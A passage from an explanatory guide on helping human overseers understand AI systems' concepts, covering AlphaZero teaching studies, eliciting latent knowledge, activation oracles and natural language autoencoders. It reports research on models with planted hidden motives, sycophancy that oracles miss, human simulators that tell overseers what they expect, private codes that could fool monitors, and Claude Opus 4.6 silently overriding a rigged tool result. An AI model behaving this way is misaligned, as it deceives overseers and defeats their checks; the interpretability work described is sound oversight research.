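They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that passed the first filter. So out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

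A concept that is novel in this sense may not be new to people. Grandmasters' games record only what people have played, and an idea may be absent from them because players thought of it and rejected it. The filter certainly doesn't select for concepts that people are unable to grasp, which would be no use to a teacher.

### What the grandmasters learned

Each of the four grandmasters worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. First they tried to find the best move in each puzzle. Then they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred line. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the tests, and nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

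Little about one of these concepts could be put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, let a pawn chase it away, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so the detour isn't the waste of time it looks like. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't advanced. In another puzzle on the same concept, White prepares to push a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept loosely, as improving one's pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and admit that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of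 the four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The 2023 version gives the last grandmaster's second score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 and would make the total 24 of 52.)

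All four grandmasters improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles. If every answer were independent, a difference this large would arise by luck about one time in fifty, and the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 40 percentage points. But the answers aren't independent, because each person gave more than twenty. Nearly half of the gain also comes from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the scores are 13 of 40 and 19 of 39, a difference that would arise by luck about one time in seven.

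Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result very unlikely to be due to chance. That standard error looks too small. Eight of the 13 concepts improved, three stayed the same and two got worse, and any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and the total give a standard error of at least about 0.32. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. It makes it likely that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero in this way, but it can't show how much they can learn, or which concepts.

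#### The missing control group

The study had no control group, and Schut says that nobody tested the grandmasters on a concept they had not studied. They may have learned the particular concepts, or only to look for the odd, slow moves that a chess program tends to play.

The second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because a student network that studied one concept's prototypes also got better on random positions, and improved on them more than a student that had studied random positions. People might well do the same. Schut replies that the grandmasters already worked with chess programs all the time, so a few more examples were unlikely to change their general approach, and that general improvement would be welcome anyway. That may be true for a chess player, but an overseer who needs to recognise one particular pattern can't count general improvement as success.

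#### The concepts they did not learn

Performance didn't improve on five of the 13 concepts. Schut lists uneven puzzle difficulty as one possible cause. Each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one unusually hard puzzle could hide real learning. Another possible cause is that the first filter used a neural network as the student, and what is easy to teach a network may be hard to teach a person.

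The third cause is what Schut calls overthinking. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but then played something else, which counted as a wrong answer. Schut suspects that they fell back on strategies they knew better. An overseer may likewise notice a newly learned warning sign but not trust it enough to act on it, so it helps to record what learners considered as well as what they chose.

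Some of the failures may have had little to do with missing concepts. One grandmaster described the puzzles as "very complicated - not easy to understand what to do", which sounds at least partly like a problem of complexity. A player who finds the right move when given a whole day probably already had the concepts and needed time to calculate.

### Evidence from larger groups

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman programs followed within two years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of these programs to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. If the program gave its own choice a 55% chance of winning and the player's move a 52%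 chance, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began leaving known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move to depart from known sequences scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After 2016, the gap was about 0.1 points.

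Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched the program's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before, so there is almost nothing to recite. These moves had improved too.
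- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred play. A player who had only memorised a line would be lost at that point, but these replies had also improved.

Memorising therefore can't explain all of the gain. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, though the timing makes it hard to think of another cause. It also doesn't show what the players learned. Some may have learned new concepts, while others may only have dropped old rules that were wrong.

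Evidence with a proper control group comes from outside board games. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to solve puzzles in which each move through a network won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later. People tend to avoid early losses, but a simple learning program found the strategy after training on 1,000 networks.

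Brinkmann and colleagues arranged participants in 30 chains of five generations. Half the chains began with eight people, and the other half with five people and three copies of the program. Everyone in a later generation saw the scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying alone. Every network was new, so reusing a solution from an earlier one didn't help.

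In the all-human chains, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In the chains that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation always learned it, and in nine of the 15 chains it survived in every generation. In a simulation by the same researchers, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer, which suggests that it matters whom people learn from.

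This is good evidence that people can learn a machine's discovery by watching and pass it on. It is weaker evidence about alien concepts, because accepting a loss now for a gain later is a familiar idea that the participants just hadn't tried. Brinkmann and colleagues offer AlphaFold as a contrasting case. This AI system predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but its discoveries have not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

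### Teaching an overseer

The fruit grower could adapt the AlphaZero procedure without any access to the system's internals:

1. Choose learners who are close to having the concept. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. Experienced apple graders are likely to be in it, and a new office manager isn't.
2. Collect examples in which the concept makes the difference. The best ones are apples that look equally sound to a grader but get very different scores from the system. A bruised apple with a high score teaches nothing, because the bruise explains it.
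3. Set test cases aside at random before the teaching starts.
4. Find out how well the learners do on some of these cases, without giving them the answers.
5. Teach. For each apple, the learner commits to an answer, then sees the system's answer, and asks about variations, such as the same apple with a duller skin. Schut and colleagues didn't let the grandmasters question AlphaZero like this, but suggest it as an improvement.
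6. Test the learners on the remaining cases, and give the same tests to a comparison group that studied randomly chosen apples.
7. Test whether the learners can tell when the system is wrong.

Four test cases per concept are far too few. The grower needs about 58 cases in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% correct. That would be a lot to ask of four grandmasters, but the grower can take cases from the thousands of apples in a packing shed.

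The comparison group helps the grower avoid mistaking gains from general practice for learning the concept. If the graders who studied the chosen examples improve from 50% to 75%, and the comparison group improves from 50% to 65%, only 10 of the 25 percentage points are due to the choice of examples.

Some of the test cases should also come from conditions new to the learners, such as another orchard or a wet season. Lomasov and colleagues tested their chess program in a similar way, shuffling the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings were no help. Their most accurate detectors became 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate, depending on the concept. A grader who does well only on apples from the home orchard may have learned something about that orchard rather than the concept. Because six of Brinkmann and colleagues' chains lost what they had learned, the grower should repeat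 the test every season and whenever the developers retrain the system.

### Copying the system and catching its errors

Most of these tests, including the one the grandmasters took, measure how often the learner gives the same answer as the system. An overseer needs more than that, because their job is to notice when the system's answer is wrong. Suppose the system judges 1,000 apples and gets 100 of them wrong. Three graders might then perform like this:

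| Grader | Agrees with the system | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the system perfectly | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagrees about 100 apples at random | 900 | about 10 | about 90 |
| Knows where the pattern misleads | 900 | 100 | 0 |

The grader with perfect agreement is useless as a check, and you can't tell the other two apart by their agreement. A person can also copy a system well using a mistaken theory of how it works, as some participants in Popowski and colleagues' study did when predicting a feed's rankings.

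To catch an error, a grader needs some idea of why the pattern works. Suppose a supplier starts waxing its apples. The wax changes their gloss, and the system passes apples that will rot. A grader who has only learned to reproduce the system's scores will pass them too, but one who has realised that the pattern reflects how fast an apple loses water can see that gloss is no longer a sign of water loss, and will pull the crate aside.

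A test of whether learners can tell when the system's normal answer is mistaken has to use the system's real mistakes, mixed with cases it got right, and count false alarms as well as catches. Altering some of the system's answers and asking learners to spot the changes doesn't test this, because a learner who could only copy the system's answers perfectly would still see that the altered ones differ from what it would normally give. That test is useful for showing whether learners would notice a broken sensor or a corrupted file.

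The grower can collect real mistakes by waiting a few months to see which apples rot. When outcomes take too long, comparing the system with an older version may help. The positions on which AlphaZero's two versions disagreed include many probable mistakes by the weaker one, and learners could practise finding those. This method would miss mistakes that both versions share.

In chess, there was little reason to test whether players could catch the program in a mistake, since AlphaZero is so much stronger than any grandmaster that its move can nearly always be treated as correct. The Go players come closer to what an overseer needs, because they could play well even after the game had left the program's preferred line, so they were doing more than reciting. But Shin and colleagues used another program to grade the moves, so we can't tell from their results whether a player could catch such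 a program in a mistake.

If the learners can predict the system but can't catch its errors, the grower should have them watch for sudden changes in its behaviour, and should keep checking its judgements against what happens in storage. If they can't even predict it, the grower can try clearer examples or different learners, and then ask whether the diagnosis was right.

A grader who does learn the pattern may still be unable to explain it. Brinkmann and colleagues asked participants how they had approached the task, and in the chains where people had learned from machines, only about 30% to 50% of each generation described the strategy, even though it fits in one short sentence. A grader who just sees that an apple is going to rot can sort apples, but can't write the rule into a contract with a supplier or defend it to an inspector. Somebody has to put the concept into words first, and may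 have to invent a new word for it.

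## If the cause is alien concepts: translating them into words

A translation puts a system's concept into words, so that people can use it without studying examples. But a language model can write a convincing definition of almost anything, and people who lack the concept will have trouble telling when the definition is wrong. The overseer therefore has to decide what would count as a correct translation before asking for one.

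### What a translation has to report

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report the information it has about things its overseers can't check. Training might produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the model represents, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would expect to hear.

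Suppose the grower trains the apple system to answer whether an apple will keep, and an experienced grader marks the answers. If an apple looks sound but will rot, a direct translator answers that it will rot, while a human simulator answers that it will keep, because the grader would think so. Their answers differ only on apples that would fool the grader. If all the training apples are easy cases, either badly bruised or plainly sound, the grader's marks are always right and both kinds of system get a perfect score.

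Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the grader makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, then every system that earns the highest possible reward is a human simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. If the grader is always right during training but would be wrong about some apples outside it, training may still produce a human simulator. So no training method that judges systems only by their behaviour can guarantee an honest one.

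The theorems prove less than the title suggests. They show that training can't exclude a human simulator, for the simple reason that two systems that behave identically in training earn identical rewards. They don't show how likely a human simulator is, and they leave room for methods that look inside the system.

For alien concepts, the more important limit is that Friedl and colleagues assume the system and its overseers divide the world into the same variables, such as temperature and rainfall, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. An alien concept breaks that assumption. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model of the world, and leave the question open. So the guarantee fails even in a case easier than the grower's.

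The grower can avoid the problem for one question by waiting to see which apples rot, because the marks then depend on the truth and not on the grader's opinion. But watching apples rot can't establish whether "how fast the apple loses water" is a good description of what the system computes, so the grower needs another kind of test for that.

### Giving the concept a new word

A language model stores each word it knows as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In neologism learning, which John Hewitt and colleagues developed in 2025, researchers add a made-up word to the vocabulary and train only its embedding:

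1. Collect responses that show the concept, such as very short answers.
2. Put the new word into requests, and adjust its embedding until the model responds to it as in the examples. Nothing else in the model changes.
3. Ask the model what the new word means.
4. Plug the definition back in. Replace the new word with the model's definition of it, and see whether the model still responds in the same way.

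Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the new word can only trigger something the model could already do. Hewitt and colleagues used such words to control flattery, wrong answers and response length. Some of the model's definitions of these words had the same effect when substituted for the words themselves.

An example from Hewitt and colleagues shows why the plug-in test isn't enough. When the model defined a word for short answers, it used the word "lack". Asking for a "lack" answer did make the model's answers shorter, but an English speaker given the same request wouldn't know what to do. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. Because a definition can work on the model without meaning anything to people, an overseer also has to test it on a person.

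The method only works on a system that takes requests in words, and the grower's system may not. It does suit alien concepts in one way, because the examples can come from the system itself. People can train a word on a set of high-scoring cases without first understanding what those cases have in common.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbaliser, a language model that has learned to read another model's activations, which a person can't do. It takes an activation from the target model, together with a question, and answers in ordinary language. One target in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* was trained to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it, and the researchers used an oracle to get the word from the model's activations. The paper of the same name by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reports that oracles could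 recover facts a model had learned in training, even when the facts appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading.

Other results are less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples ask the oracle to identify words before or after some point in a text. An oracle trained this way can often infer the text and answer from it. This is called text inversion, and it doesn't help the overseer, because any model could have answered the question after reading the same text.

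A related paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, describes further failures. When a logic puzzle lacked a key fact, an oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the target model. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. The oracle also couldn't reliably detect that a model had changed its answer to please a user when the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user.

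Poor scoring may explain some of this. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that one oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, so it was right 50% of the time on a test for this kind of flattery. But its yes/no answers left out useful information. When the researchers compared how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", it ranked a flattering case above an ordinary one in 83% of pairs.

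### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A question also gives the verbaliser a hint. If the grower asks whether the system's score measures water loss, an oracle may agree just because the suggestion is plausible. And an overseer who lacks a concept doesn't know what to ask about.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic for three Claude models. Each consists of two adapted copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training makes the result as close as possible to the original by minimising

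*L* = the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

- *h* is the original activation, scaled to a length of 1.
- *z* is the description that the verbaliser writes for *h*.
- *R*(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from *z*.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − *L*/*V*, where *V* is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If *V* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

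*L* does not require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, snippets of text and asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone usually explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

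They then train the two copies together. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, earning more reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. The finished autoencoders explain 60 to 80% of the variance.

The warm start resembles the human simulator because it trains the verbaliser to produce what Claude Opus 4.5, after reading the text, would predict the activation contains. Later training pushes the verbaliser towards describing what the activation actually contains, but only as far as that helps the reconstructor. If a model used a concept with no name, a verbaliser trained this way might well describe the nearest named concept instead.

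The score also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Nobody knows how much of this is unimportant and how much is content that can't be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the second possibility, giving the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it can't describe but other methods can detect.

#### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The best-known test of these descriptions uses a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes the rhyme with a line that ends in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, the verbaliser's description mentions a rabbit.

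To test whether this plan affects what the model writes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, subtracted the original's activation from the edited one's, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's real activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

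The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may be spread over several points in the text, or matter more at a different layer. Still, the result is much better evidence for the description than the reconstruction score is, because intervening on the model could have shown that the description was wrong, and it often had the effect the description predicted.

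#### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a more practical test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to behave in dozens of strange ways, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, all because of one hidden motive. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools for looking inside models.

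That is a clear improvement, but the success rate is still low. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual quirks but didn't reveal the motive behind them, whereas descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint revealed the motive. A description that omits something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Each description is also about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so describing every activation becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

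### Fluent descriptions with false details

The description that correctly indicated the rabbit also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as if it came from the prompt, which contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such confabulation happens at a substantial rate. The rate stayed roughly flat throughout training even as the reconstructions improved, so a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the details are true.

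The verbaliser's claims about the theme of a text were more often true than its claims about names or quotations, and even its false claims usually had something to do with the text. For example, when the model read a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but named a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't include.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw several rules from this:

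- Read descriptions for their themes and not for single details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because true claims recur more often than false ones.
- Check claims about the text against the text itself.
- Confirm anything important by a method that doesn't involve the autoencoder.

They also deleted one claim at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim made it worse on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

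All of this evidence concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An overseer is usually more interested in claims about the model, such as what it is planning, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than false details. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activation. The reconstruction would then be equally good whether the claim about softening bad news was true, false or missing.

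Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards a description only for identifying what it describes. The description can still be wrong in other ways, just as a witness can describe a man's shirt well enough for the police to pick him out of a crowd and still be wrong about what he did.

Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an earlier, independent project with a similar design, illustrates this. A decoder wrote descriptions of 1,000 activations from the model Qwen3-8B, and an encoder turned each description back into an activation. In 95.7% of cases, the result was closer to the right activation than to any of the other 999. A score this high doesn't require much understanding, because ten yes-or-no facts are enough to tell 1,000 things apart (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The facts don't even have to be correct, as long as the encoder links them to the right activation. In one text, Alice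 gave apples to Bob, but the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also compared the decoder's descriptions with linear probes. A linear probe is a list of weights, like the directions Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero, but its weights are learned from labelled examples. For the comparison, another AI model answered the same questions using only the descriptions.

| Question about the text | Right with a linear probe | Right from the description |
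|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in this biography a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is this news story about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Is it in a given language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last result was no better than guessing, because the decoder had been trained only on English. Training it on several languages raised that result to 78.5%. The descriptions lost information in arithmetic too. On problems with two-digit answers, the decoder never gave the right answer in 50 attempts, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the same activations every time.

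An overseer who already knows what to ask will usually do better with a probe than with free descriptions. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, and an overseer facing an alien concept may have no label for it. Free descriptions are most useful for suggesting what to look for.

#### Does the score notice a false claim?

Two studies have tested how much a single claim matters to the reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. Of 1,517 claims from a publicly released autoencoder, only about 2% made a noticeable difference when replaced. The test isn't very sensitive, and a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the replacement test missed effects at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, which is still very low.

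In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested another released autoencoder. Its reconstructor turned pairs of descriptions back into activations, and Denamganaï measured which of each pair came closer to the real activation. When the incorrect description was of a different conversation, the correct one came closer in all 320 comparisons. When the incorrect description differed in only one claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the correct one came closer in only 60.2%. That figure comes from just 35 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from 47% to 73% and may be no better than guessing.

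A weakness of Denamganaï's test is that it treats the verbaliser's own description as true, though such descriptions often contain false claims. Some of the "true" descriptions may have been as wrong as the alternatives. But the reconstruction's angular error supports the same conclusion. Changing one claim in a description increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

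The verbaliser and reconstructor may also develop a private code, using false wording as a signal that only they can interpret. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs with small models on artificial data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own descriptions for hidden meanings by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so private codes don't seem to be a serious problem in those models yet. Anyone who trains a new verbaliser should still repeat the check.

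Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from any claim about what the activation does, and treating that claim as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. They also note that Anthropic's advice to confirm descriptions by other methods works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check a description of a planned rhyme in several ways, but if a description suggests that a model is hiding a goal, there may be no record of the truth to check it against.

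### Attempts at more faithful descriptions

The easiest improvement is to ask the same question more than once. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, while answers that passed this filter were right 94.3% of the time. But the filter kept only 19.4% of cases, so the overseer would have no answer in about four cases out of five. It also can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently.

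Better training also helps. Bauer and colleagues wrote new practice questions that an oracle can't easily answer by guessing the text, gave it activations from five layers instead of one, trained it on the target model's own writing, and made the activation a stronger part of its input. The oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its answers also became less vague, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in its capabilities marginal and say it still hallucinates frequently.

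In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. Their verbaliser first tries to recover the text that produced the activation. A different model then answers questions using only the recovered text, so an overseer can read that text and see where an answer came from. They reward the verbaliser for recovering the gist, the details, and the right names and numbers. Their method outscored the best earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 points on detail.

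Details were still often wrong or missing, and the score for the model Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.62 out of 1. The training also made outputs repetitive. In more than a third of the outputs from one of the best versions, at least half of the short word sequences were repeats. Recovering the text is only a first step towards translating a concept, since an overseer usually has the text already and wants to know how the model interprets it.

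Dingeto changes the target model instead of the verbaliser. During training, extra outputs have to predict chosen facts from the model's activations with a linear formula, so the model learns to store those facts in an easily readable form. In a test on the small model Pythia-160M, a separate probe then ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones in 96% of pairs, compared with 82% without the extra training. Dingeto also had an adversary rewrite descriptions so that they were false but still reconstructed well. On these, the probe scored 95%, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

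This gives an overseer a good way to catch lies about the chosen facts. But people have to choose those facts before training, and they can't choose facts that depend on concepts they don't have. So it is more useful for keeping familiar concepts readable than for translating alien ones.

### Testing a translation

The grower now has a candidate translation, "apples that lose water quickly", and wants to know whether to believe it. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort and run others only if the translation passes.

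**Can people use it to predict new cases?** The grower gives the definition to people who have never studied the system's scores and asks them which apples in a new batch will score high. The test needs people rather than models, because a definition like "lack" may work only on a model. The batch should include apples whose scores would surprise a grader, since a definition that only repeats what graders expect will do well on the others.

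The definition should also be tested against a plausible rival, such as "apples with dull skin". Suppose the two definitions give the same prediction for 900 apples out of 1,000, and are correct for 810 of those. Of the 100 apples on which they disagree, the water definition is correct for 80 and the skin definition for 20. Overall, the water definition is correct 89% of the time and the skin definition 83%, so the difference would look small in a random batch. The grower should therefore look for apples on which the definitions disagree and test those instead.

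**Does the score change when the concept does?** A definition can predict scores well even if it describes something that only correlates with what the system uses. The grower could take apples with similar skins, dry some of them slightly, and see whether their scores rise. If the scores change with gloss but not with water content, the definition is wrong, even if it predicted well.

Researchers with access to a model's activations can intervene more directly, as in the rabbit experiment. They should compare the result with a random change of the same size, since any large disturbance may alter what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. When they edited the description to say that even numbers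 brought a penalty, and changed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

That result is stronger than the mouse rhyme in one way, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld add that the edit may simply have acted like a new instruction. If so, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but it doesn't show that the activation is a belief about rewards, which is what the researchers suggest.

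**Does an independent method agree?** In another case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas question, showed the same thing. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

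This kind of agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement between two verbalisers, which may have learned from the same summaries and make the same mistakes. As an independent check, the grower could weigh the apples every day to see whether the high-scoring ones lose water faster.

If a definition predicts new cases but fails the other tests, the grower can still use it as a rule of thumb in the same orchard, but not to predict the effect of a supplier changing its storage or wax. If no definition predicts new cases, the grower can give the pattern a made-up name and keep teaching it by example. The diagnosis may also need rechecking, because the obstacle may be that nobody yet knows why the system's predictions work, which a better vocabulary won't explain.

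## If the explanation is missing: research to find it

The water company's engineers still can't explain why their system is right about failing pumps 19 times out of 20. Splitting the system into parts or naming its concepts may eventually help, but the engineers don't yet know what to look for, so they have to do ordinary scientific research on the system.

### How to run the investigation

The engineers could proceed like this:

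1. Reproduce the behaviour. They run last year's sensor records through the system again and get the same warnings. They also fix a definition of a warning, so that they can compare later results.
2. Find the smallest conditions that trigger it. The system receives 40 readings for each pump. The engineers remove them one at a time, and find that the warnings hardly change when only the motor's night-time current is left.
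3. List rival explanations. Sand may be wearing the pumps down, or the seals may be leaking. It is also possible that night crews log the current more often at pumps that already sound wrong to them, so that the system is picking up the crews' suspicions.
4. Intervene to separate the rivals. The engineers divide the flagged pumps at random into groups. They flush the sand out of one group, replace the seals in another, and switch a third to automatic logging. Then they see which warnings stop.
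5. Predict new cases. Before next month's data arrive, they write down which pumps the system should flag if the surviving explanation is right.
6. Repair the cause and confirm that the behaviour stops. If sand is to blame, they fit filters at half of the stations, chosen at random. Both warnings and failures should fall there and stay the same elsewhere. If the warnings stop but the pumps keep failing, the filters have only silenced a useful alarm.

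An intervention is most informative when its likely result depends heavily on which explanation is true. Suppose the engineers consider the three explanations equally likely. They think flushing has a 90% chance of stopping the warnings if sand is the cause, 30% if it is the seals, and 10% if it is the crews. If the warnings do stop, the probability that sand is the cause rises from 33% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 69%. If a test were equally likely to succeed under all three explanations, its success would leave each of them at 33%.

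Writing down rival explanations early also stops people from searching only where they expect to find the cause. In the hidden-motive test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, the motive came from documents in the first stage of the model's training. AI auditors that could search only the data from that stage did better than auditors that could search the data from every stage. Those with full access mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed bad behaviour starts there.

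### Why Claude answered English messages in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model, someone in distress wrote that they were drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

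The evidence is against the obvious explanation, that the model answered in Russian because the prompt mentioned vodka. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations at one word can't depend on later words. At the word "next", before any mention of vodka, an activation oracle's description already referred to Russian, and a feature representing Russia was already active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the model still answered in Russian when the prompt mentioned champagne instead.

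The researchers then examined five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. Without being prompted by a question, the descriptions also suggested that the model had classed the user as a non-native speaker whose "real" language was something else.

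This happened so early, and on so little evidence, that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They guessed that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to look for traces of a foreign language in English text and answer in that language. The researchers later found training data that matched their guess and published the finding in May 2026.

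| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The word "vodka" wasn't needed to trigger Russian | The model answered in Russian with "champagne" too | Tested, on one prompt |
| The model represented the language long before using it | Descriptions of activations in five transcripts, and a Russia feature in one | Observed |
| That representation made the model switch | The representation came first | Inferred |
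| The training data contained mismatched pairs | Researchers guessed this, then found them | Confirmed |
| The mismatched pairs caused the switching | They fit the behaviour well | Inferred |

In its account for general readers, Anthropic says the training data "caused" the switching. The paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, and it reports no experiment in which anyone retrained the model without the mismatched pairs.

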